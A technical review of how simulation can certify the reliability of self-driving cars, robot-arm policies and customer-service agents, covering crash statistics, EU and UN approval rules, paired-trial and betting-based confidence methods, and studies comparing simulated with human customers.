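The sample is small. If we treat the 52 initiator cases as random draws from all such crashes, a record with no failures is still consistent with a failure rate as high as 5.6% at 95% confidence. For the 20 cases with pedestrians and cyclists, the limit is 14%.

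The researchers also have to simulate the other driver. Once the software slows down earlier than the human did, the crash record no longer shows what the other driver would have done, so the researchers have to make an assumption.

The most serious problem is that every crash in the set is one that human drivers had. A self-driving car's total crash rate is the human rate times the share of those crashes it fails to prevent, plus the rate of crashes that only it would have. A program that prevents every human crash but occasionally mistakes a lorry for the sky would score 100% on this test. Adding more old police reports would not reveal such crashes, because they have not happened yet.

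### The record on public roads

Crash counts from real roads include new kinds of crash involving automated vehicles. Companies in the United States must report crashes of automated vehicles to the federal road-safety agency, and Kusano and other Waymo researchers compared those reports with human crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises their two main studies. Over 7.1 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers, and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. A 2025 study extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

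The 80% reduction in the earlier study was based on about four crashes, a rate of 0.6 per million miles compared with 2.8 for human drivers. Even if the human rate is exactly right, a count of four is compatible with a reduction of anywhere from about 49% to 95%.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) says Waymo's total had grown to 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. Waymo publishes its crash counts by type, next to a benchmark for how many crashes human drivers would have had. In the March 2026 version, crashes with a reported injury included the following:

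| Type of crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 262 | 10 | 96% | 93–98% |
| Single vehicle | 46 | 2 | 96% | 84–99% |
| With a pedestrian | 66 | 5 | 92% | 82–98% |
| With a cyclist | 46 | 7 | 85% | 69–94% |
| With a motorcycle | 31 | 6 | 81% | 58–93% |
| Front to rear | 102 | 57 | 44% | 28–58% |

The intervals are somewhat too narrow because they account only for uncertainty in Waymo's counts and treat the benchmark as exact. Across all the crash types listed, Waymo had 111 injury crashes against a benchmark of 645, a reduction of 83% (interval 79% to 86%). It had no single-vehicle crashes in which an airbag went off, against a benchmark of 33, so by the rule of three its rate is at most about 9% of the human rate.

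The human benchmark is the weakest part of the comparison. Researchers have to correct it because people don't report all their minor crashes, and they drive on different roads and in different vehicles from the self-driving cars. A 20% error in the benchmark would hardly affect the result for intersection crashes, but would matter for front-to-rear crashes.

Insurance claims offer a partly independent check. A study of liability claims covered 25.3 million Waymo miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, the study found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for the overall driving population. Compared with human drivers in new cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

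Strong evidence shows that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do in the places where they operate, but the evidence on deaths is still thin. Waymo passed 200 million miles in February 2026, less than three quarters of the distance that RAND calculated. A fleet as deadly as the average American driver of 2013 would have an 11% chance of driving 200 million miles without a death. The national average is also a poor standard for city taxis, because it includes fast rural roads.

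The road record and the 2021 simulations both suggest that being hit from behind is hard to prevent. Front-to-rear crashes, which include these collisions, show the smallest reduction in the table. But the road record doesn't confirm the simulations' estimates, because it measures something different. The simulations estimated what share of past fatal crashes in one Arizona city the software would have prevented, while the road figures count injury crashes from any cause, in several cities and with later software. The two results could differ even if both were perfectly accurate. Checking the simulations would require a forecast of crash rates by type, for a named software version and a named city, published before the cars start driving there. Injury crashes are common enough for such a check to take months instead of decades.

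### What regulators ask of a simulator

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions under which manufacturers may use simulated evidence to get a fully automated vehicle approved. It calls the procedure a *credibility assessment*. The manufacturer has to

- describe the simulator, its assumptions and its limitations, and trace every result to the version that produced it;
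- check the code and estimate the numerical errors;
- find out which parameters affect the results most;
- compare simulated with real measurements, such as positions, speeds and the moment when braking starts;
- estimate the uncertainty in the inputs, the parameters and the structure of the model, carry it through to the results, and add safety margins to match.

All of this goes into a "simulation handbook" for the approval authority, which may run physical tests to check the simulator. The regulation also requires evidence that the people who validate and use the simulator are competent.

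The rule does not set how accurate a simulator has to be. Manufacturers choose the measures of agreement and the threshold, and have to justify them for the purpose of the test. That is reasonable for a rule that covers everything from tyre models to simulated pedestrians, but it leaves the hardest step to judgement. The scenarios used for validation must be sufficient for the simulator to "perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope". For rare crashes, nobody can test this directly. A simulator may reproduce ordinary braking manoeuvres to the centimetre and still simulate too many or too few drivers who don't brake at all.

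Approval cannot rest on computer simulation alone. The authority must also carry out or witness physical tests on a track and on the road, including lane keeping, lane changes and avoiding a pedestrian. These tests show that the car has the basic skills, but they provide little evidence about rare failures. The lane-keeping test, for example, need only last five minutes. A footnote in the regulation gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative target. By the rule of three, showing this from road data alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 miles per hour. Manufacturers may use other measures if they can show that the risk is no greater than in comparable human-driven services. They must also report how the vehicles perform in use.

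The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026. It added requirements for self-parking cars and began to lift the annual limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type, starting with those cars. It left the credibility assessment unchanged.

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved its first global rules for automated driving systems, which would extend a similar approach to many more countries. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules require a car to drive at least as well as a competent human, and the manufacturer to show that its test environments, including virtual ones, are credible. As of October 2026 the type-approval regulation is still a draft. The treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued for it on 30 July gives countries six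 months to object, and it becomes binding only if no more than a fifth of them do. The earliest it can enter into force is therefore the end of January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to do so in about a month.

The UN drafts rely less on passing particular tests than on an audit of the manufacturer's system for managing safety, a "safety case" and reports from vehicles in service, according to a co-chair of the group that wrote them, in session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. A proposal of June 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would also require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of every simulator they use. How strictly authorities will interpret these requirements depends partly on a guidance document that is still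 in draft, with a vote expected in March 2027.

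## Robot arms tested mostly in simulation

A robot arm that picks up kitchen objects may fail three times in ten, so its failures, unlike fatal car crashes, are common enough to count in ordinary tests. But for each attempt, somebody has to place the object, watch the arm, record the result and reset the table. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, say that most research studies report success rates from about 20 to 40 real trials. Even if an arm succeeds in 70% of 50 trials, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of 51% to 89% for its true success rate. A simulated arm can make thousands of attempts overnight, so developers would like to use those attempts to narrow the interval.

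### What a high correlation shows

Most of the evidence for robot simulators comes from running several policies both in the simulator and on the real robot, and comparing their success rates. An influential early example was SIMPLER (Li and colleagues, 2024), which matched the simulated robot's motion to recorded data and edited the simulated images to look like the real scene. According to Badithela and colleagues, SIMPLER ranked policies that follow written instructions in the same order as real tests did.

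Studies of this kind usually report the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, or the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical. Many also report a measure from SIMPLER, the *mean maximum rank violation*. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these values over all policies. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) explains that Spearman correlation ignores the size of the difference in real success rates. If the simulator swaps two policies with real success rates of 70% and 71%, the mistake hardly matters, and it adds at most 0.01 to a policy's rank violation.

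Physics simulators take a lot of work to set up, and many recent studies instead use *video world models*, neural networks that start from a real camera image and generate the images that would follow the robot's actions. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compared eight versions of a policy in 80 combinations of scene and instruction and found a strong linear correlation with real results. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88, with 20 real runs per policy. The highest correlation, 0.983, comes from *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), which tested six policies in 90 sessions each and found a rank violation of 0.002. In that test the world model received each policy's whole sequence of actions, so the policies never had to react to the model's incorrect images, and the test could not reveal errors that compound through such reactions.

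*GigaWorld-1* (2026) treats correlation between policies as the central measure of a world model used for testing. But the correlation can be perfect even when every simulated success rate has a large error. If three policies succeed in 30%, 50% and 70% of real trials and in 60%, 70% and 80% of simulated ones, both correlations are 1 and the rank violation is 0. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which tests policies for a surgical robot, therefore also reports the average difference between simulated and real success rates, which is 20 points in this example.

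Such errors occur in both directions. The Veo model predicted success rates below the real ones, while *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found slightly higher scores in its simulator than in reality. Both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made the tasks easier than they really were. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that its baseline model tended to generate a successful ending after a failed grasp, which is one cause of overestimated success. The line fitted to that model's results implies a score of about 9% for a policy that always fails. Additional training reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points, although this error was measured against a physics simulator, not a real robot.

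Simulated scores may also track real scores on one measure but not on another. *MANIGUARD* (2026) ran three policies in four matched settings and compared simulated and real scores. The correlation was 0.91 for completing the task but only 0.09 for the rate of safety violations. The same kinds of accident happened in simulation and on the real robot, but their simulated frequency did not help predict their real frequency. For example, one policy knocked an object over before opening a drawer in both.

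Pooling several tasks can produce a high correlation between simulated and real success rates even if the simulator ranks every pair of policies wrongly within each task. Suppose four policies have real success rates of 80, 85, 90 and 95% on an easy task and 5, 10, 15 and 20% on a hard one, and the simulator gives the same rates in reverse order within each task. The correlation over all eight points is still 0.96, because the simulator reproduces the large difference in difficulty between the tasks. *H2RBench* (2026) pools 16 combinations of method and task because four methods per task are too few for a stable correlation. It also computes the rank violation within each task, which would reveal such a reversal.

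Studies often compare simulation with reality on only a few policies. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) could check its simulator against reality on only one task, with three policies. Even the correlation of 0.983 for six policies leaves a lot of uncertainty about a seventh policy's real success rate. If the six real success rates had a standard deviation of 20 points, a straight line fitted to them would predict the seventh to within about 12 points, with 95% confidence. That calculation assumes normally distributed errors and a seventh policy that resembles the other six, which a policy optimised in the simulator probably wouldn't.

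The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) concludes that predicted success rates do not always match real ones but are still useful for ranking policies. A developer can therefore use them to choose which of several versions to keep, but they can't reliably tell a buyer how often a particular robot will drop things.

### Assuming the size of the gap

The simplest route from simulated results to a certificate is the allowance for the simulator's error that Vincent and colleagues add to their limits. Unlike a simulation-gap function, it is a single number for the whole run. If the real failure rate exceeds the simulated one by at most a, and k of n simulated runs fail, their upper limit on the real failure rate, at an error rate of δ, is

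the largest q for which P(at most k failures in n runs, each failing with probability q − a) ≥ δ

This equals the ordinary limit on the simulated failure rate plus a.

For example, suppose the arm fails in 30% of real runs and in 1,250 of 5,000 simulated runs, or 25%. The 95% upper confidence limit on the simulated failure rate is 26%. If the real failure rate is assumed to be at most ten points higher than the simulated one, the limit on the real rate is 36%. The certified success rate is then at least 64%, which is correct because the real rate is 70%. If the assumed gap is only three points, the limit is 29%, which is wrong because the arm actually fails 30% of the time.

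Vincent and colleagues varied the starting positions of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, as they had with Half Cheetah, but this time they assumed gaps of 0, 5, 10 and 15 points. The limit held with the stated confidence whenever the true failure rate was within the assumed gap. This confirms the arithmetic but isn't evidence that anyone can guess the gap for a physical robot.

Real runs, one of the two suggested sources for estimating the gap between simulated and real failure rates, don't help if they are the same few dozen trials. The simulated rate has almost no sampling error, so the gap is as uncertain as the real rate. Adding the estimated gap back to the simulated rate just gives the real rate from the 50 trials, so the simulations add nothing to the estimate. The other source is past experience with similar policies, which requires assuming that the new policy resembles them.

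### Measuring the gap with paired trials

Badithela and colleagues avoid the cancellation by running the same test conditions in both places. Their method, SureSim, uses *prediction-powered inference*, a statistical technique for combining many cheap predictions with a few real measurements:

1. Draw a large number of test conditions at random, such as combinations of an object and a starting position.
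2. Recreate each condition in the simulator and run the policy there.
3. Choose n of the conditions at random and run the real robot in those too.
4. Average the simulated scores, then add the average difference between real and simulated scores in the n pairs.

If Yᵢ is the real score in condition i and fᵢ the simulated one, the result is

estimate = (average simulated score) + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

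The sum over pairs is called the *rectifier*. Suppose the arm succeeds in 80% of 5,000 simulated conditions. In the 50 paired conditions, it succeeds 38 times in the simulator (76%) and 33 times in reality (66%). The rectifier is −10 points, so the estimate is 70%, compared with 66% from the real trials alone. The estimates differ because the 50 paired conditions happened to be harder than average in the simulator. The method corrects for this as well as for the simulator's tendency to overestimate success.

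With very many simulations, the only remaining uncertainty is in the rectifier, and the estimate has variance Var(Y − f)/n. If real and simulated scores have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, this is

2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

For a success rate of 0.7, σ² is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the standard error from 50 real trials alone is √(0.21/50) = 0.065. With a correlation of 0.8, pairing reduces it to √(2 × 0.21 × 0.2/50) = 0.041. If the simulated success rate is also 0.7, a correlation of 0.8 means the simulator and the robot disagree in about 8% of trials, or roughly four of the 50.

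When the correlation is 0.5, which corresponds to disagreement in 21% of trials, the formula gives a standard error of 0.065, the same as without the simulations. At lower correlations, including the simulations makes the estimate less precise. At 0.3, for example, the standard error is 0.077.

The relevant correlation here is between simulated and real results across trials of a single policy, whereas the studies of world models report correlations across policies. A simulator can rank ten policies correctly without predicting which objects any of them will drop.

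Badithela and colleagues use a method by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas to get an interval that holds for any number of trials. The method requires only that the scores lie within known limits. One version of SureSim computes separate intervals for the rectifier and the simulated average and adds them. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses this version in its own tests and allocates about 90% of the permitted error rate to the rectifier. The main version treats all the data as a single sample and needs far fewer simulations to produce an interval of the same width.

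Badithela and colleagues first tried the method on a policy trained on 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate. They tested it with about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and gave partial credit for a grasp without a correct release. Each evaluation used 60 real objects and up to 700 additional simulated ones. The paired scores had an average correlation of about 0.7. The average width of the 90% interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16, and the method used over 25% fewer real trials than would otherwise have been needed for an equally narrow interval. For π₀, a general-purpose robot policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction in real trials was just over 20%.

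In another test of π₀, the correlation between real and simulated scores was −0.05, and no version of SureSim beat the real trials alone. The average simulated score was fairly close to the real one, at 0.93 compared with 0.98. But the real robot nearly always succeeded, and the simulated scores did not predict its few failures. The difference between real and simulated scores had twice the variance of the real scores.

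The guarantee assumes that the paired and additional conditions come from the same distribution. The experiments did not fully meet this assumption. No large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists, so the additional simulated objects came from a different collection, after the researchers removed types with no real counterpart. In the test with a correlation of 0.59, π₀ averaged 0.820 in simulation on the paired objects and 0.772 on the additional ones. The formula lowers the estimate by about five points, on the assumption that this difference is due to chance. If the difference instead comes from using two collections, the guarantee doesn't cover the resulting error.

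The real robot's true success rate is unknown, so Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim's confidence intervals by treating one simulator as "reality" and the same simulator with different lighting as the simulation. The intervals contained the true success rate at least as often as SureSim's stated confidence level, but the two versions were unusually similar, with a correlation of 0.97.

### Giving the simulator less weight

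A small change prevents a poor simulator from making the estimate worse. Multiply every simulated score by a weight λ:

estimate = λ × (average simulated score) + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − λfᵢ)

The simulated terms cancel on average, so the estimate is correct on average for any weight chosen in advance. With very many simulations, its variance is

(σ_Y² + λ²σ_f² − 2λρσ_Yσ_f)/n

where σ_Y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores. The variance is smallest for λ = ρσ_Y/σ_f, where it equals σ_Y²(1 − ρ²)/n. This can never exceed the variance of the real trials alone. For a success rate of 0.7, 50 paired trials and equal variances, the standard errors are as follows.

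| Correlation | Real trials only | Unweighted | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.065 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.8 | 0.065 | 0.041 | 0.039 |
| 0.5 | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.056 |
| 0.3 | 0.065 | 0.077 | 0.062 |
| 0 | 0.065 | 0.092 | 0.065 |

If the correlation is 0, the best weight is 0 and the formula reduces to the average of the real trials. At a correlation of 0.8, the 50 real trials give as precise an estimate as 139 would without a simulator. More simulations would not improve on that, because the remaining error comes from the 50 pairs.

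The tester has to estimate the best weight, and can do so from earlier trials without affecting the guarantee. Estimating it from the same 50 pairs is riskier, because the weight then fits chance variation in those pairs. In 2025, Luo, Yang and colleagues proposed a related method for self-driving cars. It estimates the correlation and the remaining variance from the paired trials. In the test between two simulators, Badithela and colleagues found signs that this method's intervals became less reliable as they added simulations.

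SureSim also has a hedged version that doesn't need a weight. It allocates a quarter of the permitted error rate to an interval computed from the real trials alone, which limits how much a useless simulator can worsen the result.

### Using simulators only to place bets

Pairing requires recreating each real condition in the simulator, which may be impossible for a crumpled cloth or a half-full bag. Chen and Weng developed a method in 2026 that doesn't need pairs. It uses only real trials as evidence, and simulators affect only how quickly that evidence accumulates.

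To test each possible success rate m, the method uses an imaginary gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against m. Before each real trial the gambler chooses a stake s, and a score of y then multiplies their wealth by 1 + s(y − m). If m is the true rate, the bet is fair, and the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. So if it does reach 20, the tester can exclude m with 95% confidence, and the certificate is the range of rates not excluded.

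A simulator with mean score μ and variance v suggests the stake

s = κ(μ − m) / (v + (μ − m)²)

where κ is a number up to 1 that makes the bets more or less cautious. Suppose the arm's true success rate is 70% and the gambler bets against a rate of 40%, with κ = 1. An accurate simulator has μ = 0.7 and v = 0.21, which gives a stake of 0.3/0.3 = 1. Each success then multiplies the wealth by 1.6 and each failure by 0.6. At this rate of growth, it takes about 17 trials to reach 20.

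If the simulator predicts a success rate of 45%, the gambler stakes only 0.2 and needs about 55 trials to exclude the same rate. If it predicts 30%, the gambler bets on failures, loses money and excludes nothing. A bad simulator therefore makes the certificate wider but not invalid.

Chen and Weng use a whole bank of simulators and learn which of them to trust:

1. Compute the mean and variance of the scores in each simulator.
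2. Before each real trial, weight the simulators by how well they have predicted the real scores so far, and average their means and variances.
3. Use these averages to set a stake against every possible success rate, with a cap so that no bet can lose everything.
4. Run one real trial, then update the wealth and the weights.
5. Report the range of rates against which the wealth has never reached 20.

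With 95% probability, the true rate lies in every one of the successive intervals, so the tester can look at the interval after each trial and stop at any time. The proof of this guarantee assumes that the real trials are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, that the scores have known limits, and that each stake is fixed before the outcome.

They also bound how far the gambler falls behind one who knows the true mean and variance. The bound depends on how close the best simulator in the bank is to the truth, and it grows only with the logarithm of the number of simulators. Going from 7 simulators to 756 raises that logarithm from 1.9 to 6.6, so including many simulators loosens the bound only slightly.

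Betting and SureSim benefit from different kinds of simulator. A simulator that overstates every score by exactly 0.2 is ideal for SureSim, because the rectifier removes a constant error completely, but it leads to poor bets. In the π₀ test where paired results were almost uncorrelated, the simulator was useless for SureSim, but its average score was roughly right, so it might have led to good bets.

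Even knowing the true rate exactly would improve the betting method only to a limited extent, because the evidence still comes from the real trials. With 35 successes in 50 trials, the best possible constant stakes exclude only rates below about 53% or above about 84%. Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of 51% to 89% for the same results. SureSim has no such limit, and its estimate becomes more precise as the correlation between paired results approaches 1.

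Chen and Weng report certificates that were 51.6% narrower on average than those from nine other methods. The reduction was 32.3% with 30 or fewer trials and only 10% with ten or fewer. The averages exclude SureSim, which needs paired data and so applied to only one experiment, and the t-test and z-test, which don't guarantee their stated coverage. With a deliberately biased bank of seven simulators, the certificates were still 22.9% narrower on average, but the reduction had a spread of 60 percentage points, so some certificates must have been wider than those they were compared with.

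These figures provide little evidence about the value of simulating a robot. Some of the data were synthetic, and two other experiments replayed the results of earlier tests, in which a wheeled robot performed a version of a peg-in-hole task and a pendulum struck a four-legged robot. No matching simulator existed for either test, so Chen and Weng used banks of generic probability distributions. The gains there came from starting with many plausible means and variances and quickly favouring the ones that fit. Only the test of a humanoid robot following joystick commands used a physics engine, with a bank of three variants that differed in settings such as joint damping. Overall, this bank did about as well as synthetic banks that were much larger, and it narrowed the certificate faster in the first trials.

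### Training across a family of simulators

These certificates apply to a finished policy. Developers also try to make policies robust during training by varying the simulator's friction, masses or delays. *Domain randomisation* draws these settings at random, while *robust adversarial training* optimises the policy's performance in its worst setting.

*Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound on the sim-to-real gap for robust adversarial training. The gap is how much worse the trained policy performs in reality than the best possible policy for reality. For a task of H steps, it is at most on the order of √(δH), where δ measures the complexity of the family of simulators. Making the task four times as long therefore roughly doubles the bound, whereas the bound from the classic simulation lemma grows sixteenfold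 while errors are small.

The bound grows so slowly because the policy can use its history to identify which member of the family it is in. Hu and colleagues construct a learning algorithm that does this in any member with a total extra loss of order √(δH). Robust training minimises the extra loss in the worst member, so its policy's worst-case extra loss cannot exceed that algorithm's.

The theorem covers stable linear systems with normally distributed noise and a quadratic cost. A gripper closing on an object is not a linear system, because the forces change abruptly on contact. The bound also omits constants needed to calculate a number. It doesn't limit the failure rate either, since even the best possible policy may drop some objects.

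Its most important assumption is that one of the simulators in the family matches reality. If the simulators cover every plausible weight and friction but treat all objects as rigid, none of them matches a real sponge. According to Hu and colleagues, an earlier analysis of domain randomisation by Chen and colleagues (2021) also requires a substantial probability of drawing a simulator very close to reality. With ten independent settings and a 10% chance of getting each one close enough, that probability would be one in ten billion.

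In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) study the case in which no simulator setting matches reality. They show that directly transferring the simulator's best policy cannot efficiently reduce the gap to the real optimum below the order of the per-step model error. They instead use the simulator to train policies that explore, run those policies on the real robot to collect varied data, and learn the task from that data. Their reasoning is that touching an object in many ways takes less precision than completing a task with it.

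In a test on a real arm that had to push a puck, the directly transferred policy failed in all six trials, and the method with exploration succeeded in all six. At 95% confidence for each, the success rate is at most 39% for direct transfer and at least 61% for the method with exploration, so the difference is clear, although six trials are too few to estimate either rate precisely. But the method with exploration learns from real data, so its success gives no guarantee for a policy that has only run in simulation.

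### Conditions outside the real trials

SureSim and the betting method certify average performance over the conditions the real trials were drawn from. If those trials used toy kitchen items on one table over one week, the certificate doesn't cover wet glasses, another kitchen or a gripper with six months of wear. An assumed gap between simulation and reality can cover such conditions only if somebody can justify the size of that gap without running real trials there.

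The results for π₀ show that omitting one condition can substantially raise a policy's average score. With objects in three starting positions, the policy's average real-world score was 0.983. When Badithela and colleagues included a fourth position, the average fell to 0.825. If the four positions were equally common, the score in the fourth was only about 0.35. A certificate based on the first three positions could have correctly stated that the average there was above 0.9, but it would not have predicted the score in the fourth.

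The fourth position was also the hardest in the simulator, so a tester who ran the simulations first would have had good reason to include it in the real trials.

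## Customer-service agents tested on simulated users

An agent that handles orders for an online shop can be tested on a copy of the order database, which behaves exactly like the original, whereas testing a robot arm in simulation requires imitating physics. The customer is harder to imitate. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to play the customer.

τ-bench has 115 tasks at an invented shop and 50 at an invented airline. In each task, the model playing the customer gets a private instruction about who it is and what it wants. The agent gets the company's rules and tools for reading and changing the database. It can't see the customer's instruction.

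### One exchange, from request to score

In the first retail task, the customer is Yusuf Rossi, who has received an order of five items. He wants to exchange his keyboard for one with clicky switches and his thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with a coloured backlight, he will take one without a backlight. The rules allow only one exchange per order and require the agent to list all the items to be exchanged first.

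With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the agent, the conversation went as follows:

1. The customer gave the order number and asked about making a couple of exchanges.
2. The agent asked for an email address. The customer preferred to give a name and postcode, and the agent found the account.
3. The agent asked which items to exchange, and the customer described only the keyboard.
4. The backlit version was out of stock, so the customer chose the one without a backlight and confirmed the exchange.
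5. The agent made the exchange, which changed the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested".
6. The customer brought up the thermostat. The agent found a suitable one, but the exchange tool accepts only orders marked "delivered" and returned an error.
7. The agent transferred the customer to a human colleague.

A program then compares the final database with the single correct outcome, which the benchmark's designers wrote in advance. It also checks that the agent's messages contain any information the customer needed. The correct outcome here was one exchange of both items, so the agent scored 0, with no credit for the keyboard.

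GPT-4o passed 61.2% of retail tasks and 35.2% of airline tasks. A retail pass is weak evidence that an agent follows the company's rules, because GPT-4o still passed 56.8% of retail tasks when Yao and colleagues removed the rules from its instructions. On the airline tasks, where the rules are less intuitive, removing them cut its pass rate from 33.2% to 10.8%.

### People in the customer's place

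In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States play the customers. They collected three conversations for each of the 165 tasks, all with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They then ran the same tasks and agent with 31 models as the customer: 18 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, nine open models, and four trained specially to imitate users or human conversation.

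The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, reaching 77.8% with one of them. If the 495 human conversations were independent, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true rate with people between about 57% and 70%, so chance in the human sample doesn't explain the 77.8%. That figure is the highest of 31 results, though, so it is probably partly due to luck.

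Simulated customers also wrote differently from people. The table compares GPT-4o in the customer's role with the human participants.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| With a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| With an expression of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Proposing a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers put the agent in an "easy mode". The simulated customers volunteer information early, stay cooperative when the agent makes mistakes and rarely get annoyed. In one task, a person returning an air purifier answered the agent's questions in fragments and needed eight turns, while GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences and needed three. In another, the agent found that a reservation was not for the trip the customer had described. The person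 kept saying it was the wrong reservation, but GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to it anyway.

These examples illustrate the pattern but don't show how common it is. The figures in the table come from matching words and phrases, and Zhou and colleagues warn that the figures cover all messages, not just replies to the agent's mistakes.

They also combined behaviour, task outcomes and survey answers into a score from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a simulator resembles people. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

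Simulated customers can resemble real ones poorly and still predict the agent's success reasonably well. One component of the resemblance score is a *calibration error*. Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, find the absolute difference between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers at each level, and average the five results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Next-80B had calibration errors of 8 to 9 percentage points, about the same as between groups of people, even though their overall resemblance scores were only 60 to 68.

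### Which people

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with a more varied set of people. They recruited nine groups, most with about 40 participants: white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, each in three age bands, and young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person did four of 18 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent.

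Even among simulated customers alone, the agent's success rate varied with which model played the customer. On all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

On the 18 tasks, the agent succeeded 50.0% of the time when GPT-4o played the customer and 45.2% when Americans did. Among the Americans, the rate was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English, almost the same as the simulated rate, but 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rate was 52.1% for the first group and 33.4% for the second, although the second had only 22 people. The difference between the two dialect groups remained statistically significant after adjusting for age, education and experience with AI. With young adults in India,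 Kenya and Nigeria, the agent succeeded 44% to 46% of the time, and the differences between countries were not significant.

Seshadri and colleagues found some of the same differences in behaviour. GPT-4o used polite expressions in 39.2% of its messages, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions in 18.8%, compared with 9.8% for people. Average message length was similar, so an evaluation that checked only length would have missed these differences.

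Conversations with simulated customers and with people also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of those with people. They blamed the customer alone for 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of those with people. A developer who looked only at simulated failures would therefore spend too much effort on the agent's mistakes and too little on handling customers who misunderstand or leave things out.

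Their claim about difficulty is less secure. They report that simulation underestimates success on the hardest tasks (0% simulated, 30.8% with Americans) and overestimates it on moderate ones (60% simulated, 39.0% with Americans). But they used the same five simulated runs both to sort the tasks by difficulty and to calculate the simulated success rates. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing all five runs and being counted as a 0% task. Some of the apparent error would therefore have appeared even if they had compared these runs with a second set of simulated runs.

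### An error that depends on the agent

In the study by Zhou and colleagues, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, so the total variation distance between their messages is at least 0.28. If the distance were that large at every turn, up to 96% of conversations could diverge within ten turns under the simulation lemma, so the lemma would provide no useful guarantee. The agent's success rate with GPT-4o as the simulated user was still within about ten percentage points of its rate with people, probably because many differences in wording never affect the database.

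A few differences in what the customer writes do affect the result, and an early one can decide whether the task succeeds. Yusuf Rossi's exchange failed after the customer answered an open question by describing only one of the two items. The agent should have asked about the other item, but it would have been much less likely to make that mistake if the customer had named both at once. After the agent exchanged the keyboard, nothing the customer wrote could change the order's status back to "delivered".

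The customer's next message depends on what the agent wrote, so the simulator's error differs between agents. Suppose agent A always asks for the full list of items and completes 75% of its tasks. Agent B acts on the first item the customer mentions, so it completes 95% of tasks when the customer names everything at once and none otherwise. If 80% of simulated customers name everything at once, B completes 76% of its tasks in simulation, slightly more than A. If 30% of real customers do so, B's rate falls to 28.5% in deployment, while A's stays at 75%.

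Neither study can show whether such reversals happen, because people talked to only one agent in each. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their test with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and found that their ranking of five simulators by resemblance to people was largely unchanged, but this ranking does not compare agents.

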